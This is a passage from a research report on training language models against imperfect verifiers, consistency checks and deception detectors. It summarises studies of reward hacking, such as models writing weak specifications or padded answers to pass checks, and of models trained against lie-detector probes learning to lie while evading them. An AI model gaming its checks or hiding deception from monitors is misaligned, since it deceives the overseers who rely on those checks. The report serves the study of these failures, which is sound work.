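Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with new training software, a second language model and other settings. Training on the sufficiency proxy lowered faithfulness relative to the exact reward in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them the difference was more than twice its standard error. The drops were smaller than in the original experiment, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with about 0.22. They tested several explanations for this, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it. The model's starting ability did affect the size of the drop. A weak model's faithfulness barely fell, but after more preliminary training the same model's faithfulness fell by 0.087.

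The formula linking selection error to damage needs similar caution. The researchers ran the audit behind the formula and the table's figures after the original training runs had finished. An earlier audit, done before any training, had given similar values of 0.208 for the sufficiency proxy and 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier. In the new runs, optimistic verifiers again did more damage relative to their ranking error, but the numbers in the formula changed. Developers can therefore use the audit to identify risky verifiers, but not yet to predict how much a model will lose.

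They also tested the padded model on five real access policies. It cited nearly everything relevant, with a recall of 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 was about the lowest of the six models compared. Its F1 score of 0.779 was still the highest, though the differences in F1 were too small to be reliable. Even an exact score can hide padding if it combines two measures and a high value on one offsets a low value on the other.

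### Half a specification

The same problem arises with formal verifiers, which prove that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification has *preconditions*, which the inputs must satisfy, and *postconditions*, which the results must then satisfy.

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) trained models to write specifications for finished programs. The reward depended on whether Dafny could prove that the program met the specification. Earlier benchmarks used the share of outputs that pass this check as their standard measure of success. This pass rate rose significantly during training, but the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference version kept falling. As with vacuous satisfaction, the models passed the check by specifying less. They left out conditions that were hard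 to prove and wrote trivial ones instead.

Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications that pass two further checks:

- reference precondition ⟹ model's precondition
- reference precondition ⟹ (model's postcondition ⟹ reference postcondition)

The model's specification must therefore cover at least the same inputs and constrain the results at least as tightly. Suppose a program returns the larger of a and b. The specification "the result is at least a" is true but doesn't imply that the result is at least b, so it doesn't receive the extra reward. With this reward, specification quality stopped falling, but the pass rate was slightly lower.

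This is direct evidence that a fuller rule can prevent the loss, but it has two limits. The reference specifications came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rule is only as complete as those references. Yan and colleagues also measured quality with the same two checks they had added to the reward.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) gave models a specification and asked for a program. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of this gain was real, but many specifications were too weak to define the task. One required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned zero passed. Another contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it.

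Tan had a language model rate the tasks and kept 1,149 of 2,334, dropping those that were too easy or poorly specified. In a new run on this set, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The filter made the tasks harder in general, so the drop from 58.1% doesn't measure the share of answers that exploited weak specifications.

### Leaky test suites

These results suggest that a model trained on a partial check will learn to exploit what the check misses. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on ordinary programming tasks and found much less harm. Zhang wrote down the main hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

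The tasks come from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds roughly 100 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems using the original tests as the reward, and an identical model using the extra tests. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run.

The model trained on the original tests earned a reward 8.37 percentage points higher than the other model. On 292 problems that neither model had trained on, scored with the extra tests, it did 0.20 points worse. The statistical upper limit on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point threshold for concern that Zhang had set in advance. Both models improved during training, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat. That share also did not grow when Zhang ran two other models for 800 steps, although the data for one of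 them were too noisy to rule out a modest rise.

The original tests were unreliable throughout. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share closely predicted on which problems faulty programs would be rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

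A program that fails an extra test isn't always wrong, because some of the extra tests are faulty. Zhang checked all 2,821 such programs from the first model and confirmed real errors in 48%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points.

Zhang therefore agrees with Arunkumar and colleagues that an audit that takes few resources can find a verifier's weak spots before training, and that the training reward can overstate what a model has learned. Zhang disagrees about the consequences, at least for small models and short tasks. The original tests lost little value as a check during training. A pass on a leaky problem was already poor evidence before training and remained about as poor afterwards.

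### Errors that a model can repeat

The difference probably depends on whether one trick works on many questions. A model can reuse the trick of listing the trains in every train puzzle, or of citing every feature in every access decision, but a faulty program that passes three tests for one Python problem won't help with the next. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that training on the leaky tests rewarded errors the models were already making and didn't teach them a new way to cheat.

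Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers both the train puzzles and the leaky tests, similarly conclude that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the verifier makes one. The clearest evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which planted errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier wrongly rewarded the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier. When it rewarded opening with "Certainly", accuracy held at 64.3%. When a planted error worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found that a verifier's overall error rate poorly predicted which of these outcomes would follow.

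Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give an extreme example in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Their model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that passed the verifier and 40% wrong answers that failed. If the model reproduced that mixture, the verifier would have detected 40 of every 70 wrong answers, or 57%. After reinforcement learning, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed but only 2.2% were correct, so the verifier detected about 0.6% of the wrong answers.

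The set-up made cheating easy, so the numbers are weak evidence about ordinary training. But Moya and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on the set-up. If a verifier would give the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong, training produces the same logs, rewards and model parameters in both cases. No analysis of those records can then show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. To find out, developers need information about correctness from another source.

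Their remedy is to audit a sample of accepted answers and adjust training to make the wrong ones less likely without slowing the rise in the pass rate. In the digit task, this raised correctness to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

### Would the renaming check keep its value?

Training can't reduce the detection rate of a complete rule, because no wrong answer can pass it. A partial rule lets some wrong answers pass, and training can make those answers more common, which lowers the detection rate. After training, the sufficiency proxy still detects an explanation that leaves out an important feature. It never tested whether the cited features are relevant, and it is no longer useful for judging that.

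In practice, a rule is complete only with respect to a stated goal. Arunkumar and colleagues could calculate faithfulness exactly because they had defined it as a formula, but on the real policies the padded model scored highest under that same formula. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi point out that a proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that somebody still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

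The renaming check is more complete than the label check, but a model could still pass both by describing each eastbound train by its features instead of its name, with a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or two green cars, or…" Renaming the trains doesn't affect this list, so it passes as long as no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, even though it doesn't explain why the trains go east. Neither check measures the rule's length or tests it on new trains.

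Helff and colleagues' controlled experiment doesn't show whether the model trained on the renaming check learned to list trains by description. The near-zero gap between the two scores means that it did not learn to list them by name, but a list of descriptions would score the same on both checks. They did not score that model's answers with a third check, and the result from Moya and colleagues implies that the training records couldn't settle the question. Lists of descriptions may also be too long and awkward for a model to find by chance, in which case the renaming check would keep most of its value. A direct test would be to run the model's rules on new trains labelled by the original hidden rule. A rule such as "has a red car" would still classify these trains correctly, while a list of descriptions would mostly fail.

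## Consistency between a model's answers

A model's rule can be tested on new trains because the puzzle's makers know the hidden rule. Nobody can check a forecast about 2028 against the outcome until 2028. Before then, people can use *consistency checks*, as Fluri and colleagues did for the US Senate. These checks test whether a model's answers to related questions fit together.

Strong models still fail such checks. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on 350 families of questions, each containing an original and several rewordings. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across only 60.3% of the families. GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy and was consistent across 86.6%, while the reasoning model o4-mini was consistent across 96.9%. Most contradictions came from rewordings that changed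 the logical form, and few came from putting a sentence into the passive voice.

### Ten checks for forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests models that give probabilities for future events. In the table of its ten checks, F(P) is the probability the model gives to event P.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| NEGATION | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
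| PARAPHRASE | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same |
| CONSEQUENCE | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q |
| AND | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 |
| OR | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) |
| ANDOR | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| BUT | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| COND | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
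| CONDCOND | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| EXPEVIDENCE | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

Suppose a model gives a bill a 40% chance of passing the lower house, and a 50% chance of passing the upper house if it passes the lower. Under COND, the model must give a 20% chance that the bill passes both.

Paleka and colleagues build each check from one or more ordinary forecasting questions. A language model writes related questions, and a second call to a model discards sets whose questions aren't related in the intended way. The forecaster then answers each question in a separate query, and a program compares the answers.

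### The arbitrage measure

One way to score forecasts for an event and its negation is to measure how far their sum is from one. By that measure, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 are as bad as forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues wanted a score that treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious and has the same unit for all ten checks.

They treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns log(p/p₀) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. When forecasts contradict each other, the trader can make a profit whatever happens. The *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For forecasts a on an event and b on its negation, it is

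−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01. The trader moves the two prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the guaranteed profit is 0.01 or more, so this pair is right at the threshold. For the pair 0.89 and 0.01, the guaranteed profit is 0.057, more than five times as much.

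A second, *frequentist* measure compares the model with a hypothetical consistent forecaster whose answers contain some random noise. It is the number of standard deviations between the model's answers and what that forecaster would give.

### Consistency and accuracy across models

Paleka and colleagues tested whether results on the checks were related to accuracy, using questions that had since been settled. They took 242 from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the events came after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

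Models often failed the checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed NEGATION on 58% of the pairs from the prediction sites. Across models, violations of some checks correlated strongly with forecasting error, with a correlation of 0.92 for COND on the prediction-site questions. For other checks, the correlation was near zero or negative. It was −0.36 for NEGATION on the news questions, where models that contradicted themselves more tended to forecast slightly better.

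Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. They compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, and found correlations of 0.55 on the prediction-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks together, scored with the arbitrage measure, had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, only a little higher. The sample was also small. After they excluded forecasters that did worse than guessing, at most 14 were left, and many of these were the same model with a different prompt.

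These correlations can help someone choose between models, but they don't show how many of one model's bad forecasts a check would flag.

### A forecaster that always answers 50%

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster can pass PARAPHRASE, EXPEVIDENCE and NEGATION by answering 50% to everything. Working through the other seven conditions, which is this report's own calculation, shows that it passes four of those as well. It fails only three checks:

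- BUT, which would require 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5
- COND, which would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5
- CONDCOND, which would require 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

The table sets this beside the correlations that Paleka and colleagues measured between violations, on the arbitrage measure, and Brier scores.

| Check | Prediction-site questions | News questions | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
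| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| BUT | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
| NEGATION | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| ANDOR | 0.20 | 0.02 | Passes |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | −0.11 | Passes |
| OR | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |

The three checks that the 50% forecaster fails (COND, CONDCOND and BUT) have the highest correlations on the news questions. On the prediction-site questions, COND and CONDCOND are again at the top, while BUT is near the bottom. BUT's low score may be a quirk of the arbitrage measure, since its correlation is 0.67 under the frequentist measure.

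The likely reason is that these three checks require a compound event and its parts to have different probabilities. "P and Q" usually has to be less likely than P alone, so a model can't pass by answering 50% to everything. This suggests that COND, CONDCOND and perhaps BUT are harder to pass with uninformative answers than the other seven checks, which would lose their value sooner if developers trained a model to pass them. AND is a reason not to read too much into this pattern, because it correlates well with accuracy in both columns even though the 50% forecaster passes it. None of these models had been trained on the checks, so nothing in particular had pushed them toward uninformative answers that pass.

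Combining checks catches any forecaster that gives the same answer to every question. Always answering 0% meets nine of the ten conditions and fails only NEGATION. A constant answer can satisfy NEGATION only at 50%, which fails at least one other check. But a forecaster can pass every check in the table by treating each basic event as an independent coin toss and calculating the compound ones, giving 25% to "P and Q", 75% to "P or Q" and 50% to "Q given P". Its Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25. This strategy requires recognising how the questions are built, which a language model could plausibly learn.

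Some of the rules in use are much easier to satisfy trivially. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to label data without human answers, partly by using logical rules such as "two different answers cannot both be true". Labeling every answer false satisfies that rule. The paper's main measure is therefore accuracy against the benchmark's own labels.

### Adjusting forecasts to pass

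The trader's final prices are always consistent with each other, so Paleka and colleagues tried using them as improved forecasts. Their *ArbitrageForecaster* takes a question, generates the related questions for a chosen check, gets the model's forecast for each, and returns the trader's final price for the original question.

Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent doesn't guarantee that the new forecasts pass the checks. Suppose a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to a question, its paraphrase and a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The method averages neighbouring forecasts and returns about 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for its paraphrase, which still disagree. The researchers therefore also applied the method to its own output, up to four times. They estimated that doing this with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only a few combinations.

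The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds. The figures are Brier scores or average violations on the arbitrage measure, and lower is better for both.

| | Unadjusted | Adjusted for NEGATION | Adjusted for PARAPHRASE | Adjusted for both | Adjusted for EXPEVIDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
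| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| AND | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| BUT | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| COND | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| CONDCOND | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment reduced violations of the check it targeted, but Paleka and colleagues conclude that the adjustments did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the other checks. Adjusting for NEGATION cut NEGATION violations by almost 90% but doubled those of BUT and COND and made the forecasts less accurate. Adjusting for EXPEVIDENCE reduced violations of all ten checks and made the forecasts slightly more accurate.

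NEGATION may cause its damage by pulling forecasts towards 0.5. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.2 and its negation 0.3, the trader moves the event's probability to about 0.43. A model that often gives too little probability to both an event and its negation would end up with many forecasts near 0.5, where BUT, COND and CONDCOND fail. Paleka and colleagues did not test this explanation.

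The experiment changed answers after the model had produced them, without training any weights. It shows that forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, but it doesn't show what gradient descent would do. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measure could learn to exploit it.

### Fine-tuning on facts and rules

There is some evidence that training a language model to be consistent can make it more accurate. Novikova and colleagues found surprisingly few methods that raise consistency at all, so the evidence is thin. In one of the clearer cases, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model using the semantic loss.

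Calanzone and colleagues use simple facts, such as whether a daffodil is a flower, and 2,224 rules, such as "if it is a flower, it is mortal". The training set has 1,072 facts about seven entities, and the test set has 12,636 facts about 85 others. When the training data say that a daffodil is a flower, they add that fact to the rule, which becomes "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal". The model must then accept both parts, so it can't satisfy a rule vacuously by denying a premise that is a known fact.

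The experiments compared the semantic loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts. In the first comparison, both methods used only facts that serve as premises, and the model had to infer the conclusions. In the others, both used a random share of all the training facts. The scores for facts are F1 scores from 0 to 1. Consistency is the share of rules that hold, counting only rules whose premise the model accepts, so denying a premise earns no credit.

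| Facts used in training | Method | All facts | Premises only | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Premises | Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Premises | Semantic loss | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all | Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 5% of all | Semantic loss | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all | Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 10% of all | Semantic loss | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
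| 75% of all | Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 75% of all | Semantic loss | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The fairest comparison for the first result is with the original model, because ordinary fine-tuning on premises failed badly. About 90% of the facts are false, and the fine-tuned model learned to call nearly everything false. The semantic loss raised the score on facts from the original model's 0.81 to 0.96 for entities not seen in training. This is good evidence of learning, because the score depends on correct answers and not on the rules. The consistency score of 0.99 is weaker evidence, because that test applies the training rules to new entities.

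The advantage disappeared with more data. With 10% of the facts, the semantic loss made the model more consistent but slightly less accurate, and with both 10% and 75% the model scored lower on premises than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. The results also come from one small model and one data set. In *P-Adapters* (2021), which studied how to get the same factual answer from differently worded prompts, training for consistency raised consistency slightly but did not change accuracy.

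### Training forecasters on consistency

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the experiment that Paleka and colleagues left undone. GPT-5.1, with web search, first forecasts a question and about six related ones, giving its reasoning for each. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the forecasts and reasoning and revises the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model on a loss with three roughly equal parts: the Brier score, a penalty for inconsistency, and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts.

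They tested it on 1,587 questions published after the smaller model's release. The Brier score fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The average squared error on negation pairs fell 89%, so the typical gap between a pair's sum and 1 shrank from about 0.22 to 0.07. A monitor with the threshold of 0.2 used at the start of this report would go from flagging many of these pairs to flagging few. The forecasts improved, but by much less than the drop in violations suggests. Some of the Brier score is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster can't know how uncertain events will turn out.

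Yuan and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and compared it with simpler ways of making forecasts consistent. The table shows changes from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. "Sums" covers sets of probabilities that must add up to one, and "ordering" covers cases where one event implies another.

| Method | Brier score | Violations: sums | Violations: ordering |
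|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Smallest change that satisfies every rule | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The consistency penalty made the forecasts more consistent but had no measurable effect on their accuracy, since the difference between −9.3% and −9.7% is well within chance. Without the reasoning, the model still learned to be consistent but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The methods in the last two rows both removed every violation, but one made the forecasts a little better and the other made them worse.

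In the second row, leaving out the penalty did not reduce accuracy, and negation errors were about four times as large as under the full method. Anyone using the rule as a check would therefore have larger violations to detect. However, Yuan and colleagues did not measure whether the remaining violations could be used to identify the worst forecasts. The penalty may also be worth keeping because consistent forecasts are useful in themselves to someone who has to act on them.

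That row also shows that training on outcomes alone removes many contradictions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on about 50,000 questions made from news articles, with a reward for accuracy and calibration, and then ran the checks from Paleka and colleagues. Violations of most checks fell, including PARAPHRASE by a third and CONSEQUENCE by two-thirds on the arbitrage measure, but violations of NEGATION rose. The size of the overall gain is unclear, because the main text gives 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist one, while the appendix gives 15% and 4%. The reward never included the checks, so training did not reward the model for passing them without forecasting better. The drop in violations is therefore better evidence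 of improvement than the same drop would be after training on the checks.

### Rewarding agreement

The simplest consistency rule is that a model should give the same answer each time it gets the same question. Developers can turn this into a reward without knowing the correct answers. The model answers a problem many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every attempt that matches it.

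Suppose a model answers a maths problem ten times, giving 12 four times, 15 three times and three other numbers once each. Training that rewards the most common answer will reward 12 even if the right answer is 15, and by the end the model may answer 12 every time. A user could then no longer tell from disagreement between the answers that the model had been unsure. If the right answer is 12, the same training makes the model more reliable.

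*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, under such a reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster than it did when the model was trained on the correct answers. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

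A model can also satisfy the rule without attempting the problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), one model trained to agree with itself ended up answering "0" to different problems. The forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies its rule in the same way. The outcome depends heavily on what the model knew beforehand. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics before this training, improved on maths and science even when the rewards came from their own outputs. Llama models did not, though one did after the researchers first trained it on worked-out reasoning.

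*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes early gains followed by collapse as a known risk of majority-vote training. One response is to make the rule harder to satisfy, as in *Co-rewarding* (2025), which rewards agreement between a model's answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it. The accuracy of the majority answer stayed stable under this reward but fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. A model can still satisfy the stricter rule by answering "0" to every question.

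*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation of why majority voting often works even though some of its labels are wrong. When the wrong votes across a batch of problems push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and the correct votes determine what the model learns. The errors add up if they push in a shared direction, as they would when "0" wins the vote on many problems.

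## Training against detectors that read a model's internals or reasoning

The rules in the previous sections test a model's outputs, so they can't expose a lie when the only evidence against it is something the model has read and the user hasn't. Developers can look for such lies in the numbers a model computes as it writes, or in the reasoning it writes down before answering. If they also train the model to stop setting off these detectors, it is unclear, as with rules, whether it stopped because its behaviour improved. Experiments on detectors often settle this because they measure the behaviour separately from the detectors' results, which few experiments on rules do.

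### Probes and reasoning monitors

When a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the text has some property, such as being deceptive. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each activation h a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

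The probe flags the text if the score is above a cutoff. Researchers fit the weights to examples they already know to be honest or deceptive. Earlier probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in test scenarios while flagging 1% of honest ones, according to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025).

Lowering the cutoff makes the probe miss fewer lies but raise more false alarms, so researchers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that the probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

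A reasoning monitor is usually a language model that reads another model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

### A lie detector that helps label the training data

Cundy and Gleave built a data set of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question, and two responses, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A response counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the background facts, so there is little room for dispute about which response is deceptive.

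They imagined a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice it, while expensive ones spot every lie. The developer pays for expensive labels on 5% of the examples, fits a linear probe to them, and uses the probe to flag likely lies in the rest. Each response then has a reward:

- 2 for a lie that the probe misses
- 1 for the truth
- −1 for a lie that the probe catches

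A standard formula turns the rewards into preferences between the two responses:

P(labeller prefers the lie) = exp(reward of lie) / [exp(reward of lie) + exp(reward of truth)]

The scheme gives a lie a 73% chance of winning if the probe misses it and a 12% chance if the probe catches it (the paper's text says 5%). It therefore still favours lies that the probe misses, as Cundy and Gleave acknowledge.

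They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on these preferences in two ways. With GRPO, the method used in most of the verifier experiments, the model wrote several responses to each question and a reward model trained on the labels scored them. This is *on-policy* training, because the model learns from its own responses. The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), was *off-policy*, because the model learned only from the pairs already in the data set. GPT-4o then judged how many of the trained model's responses were deceptive.

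When the probe detected less than about 70% of the lies in the data set, on-policy training produced models that lied in more than 85% of their responses. Off-policy training kept that rate below 25% at realistic detection rates. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Training | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Responses that were lies after training | Probe scores after training |
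|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% | Much like those of honest responses |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% | Nearly all below the cutoff, but many well above those of honest responses |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% | Higher than those of honest responses, even though most responses were true |

In the second row, the probe had become almost useless at its original cutoff. A lower cutoff would still have caught many of the lies, but with more false alarms. For the third model, a lower cutoff would mostly have flagged true responses.

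### Exploration, accuracy and drift

Cundy and Gleave identify three factors that determined whether models became honest or learned to evade the probe. One is how much the model explores. If the probe catches a lie with probability d, lying gets an average reward of 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d, compared with 1 for telling the truth. A model that lied indiscriminately would gain only if the probe caught fewer than a third of its lies. The on-policy models lied even at detection rates twice as high, because they could try many responses and learn which ones scored well. The detection rate on the data set's lies was therefore a poor guide to the lies they eventually told. The off-policy models got no feedback on their own attempts, and their rate of lying stayed closer to the rate at which the labels favoured lies.

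The second factor is the probe's accuracy. When the probe caught over 90% of lies, the labels contained few examples of rewarded lies, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that the reward model didn't learn to recognise them. A stronger reward model, with access to the true rewards, generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. The runs that produced honest models are therefore less reassuring about larger models, which may need fewer examples to learn which lies a probe misses.

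The last factor is the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

return = reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, around 90% of responses were undetected lies when β was below 0.05. As β rose, deception fell towards zero. With a probe that caught 91% of lies, β had much less effect. The penalty works by keeping the model similar to the starting model, which its developers had already trained to be honest, so it would presumably do little good if the starting model often lied.

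The evidence comes from one data set and simulated labellers. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a later study from the same organisation, FAR, tested deception probes on coding tasks where models learn to cheat by hard-coding the expected test results. Some models learned to evade the probes, but training produced honest models when the drift and detector penalties were both strong enough, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*.

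*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentive more generally, for an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average after penalties, training can favour violations that the monitor misses, and further training can make the agent better at avoiding detection. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

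### Probes on a model that is changing

Cundy and Gleave always ran their probe on the original model's activations, even when the trained model had written the response. Training could change the text but not how the probe scored a given text. The probe was therefore a fixed function of the output, like a logical rule.

Similarly, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward a 12-billion-parameter model for retracting or correcting its own false claims, and ran those probes on a frozen copy of the model from before training. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with. The other 48 came from corrections the model made when a separate set of probes flagged a likely error. This is good evidence that probes can help a system produce fewer errors, but much weaker evidence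 about what training on them does to the model.

If the probe instead reads the model in training, the model's activations can change until the score looks good. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. The probe's score went directly into the loss, together with a penalty for drifting from the original model. For a single probe with score z, the loss on each word or word fragment was

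max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower, safely on the harmless or honest side. The researchers compared frozen probes with probes that they kept adjusting to the model's current activations as training went on.

The harmfulness experiments started from models that complied with dangerous requests. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With continuously updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, but the models seldom refused outright. They often treated a dangerous request as innocent, for example by answering a question about bombs with a recipe for fajitas, and many responses were garbled. The probe loss only penalises harmful text, so a model can lower it without giving a good answer.

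The honesty results were cleaner. The test measured whether a 14-billion-parameter model would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. With updated probes, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type, and its answers stayed coherent. The researchers chose the version of each model that scored highest on this same benchmark, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

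New linear probes, fitted after training, could still detect both properties. For dishonesty, they had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original model. For harmfulness, the figures were 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. The probes classified ready-made responses from a labelled data set, so the results show that the trained models still represent the difference between honest and dishonest text, but are weaker evidence about whether a probe would catch the lies these models still tell.

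### When a probe only seems to have failed

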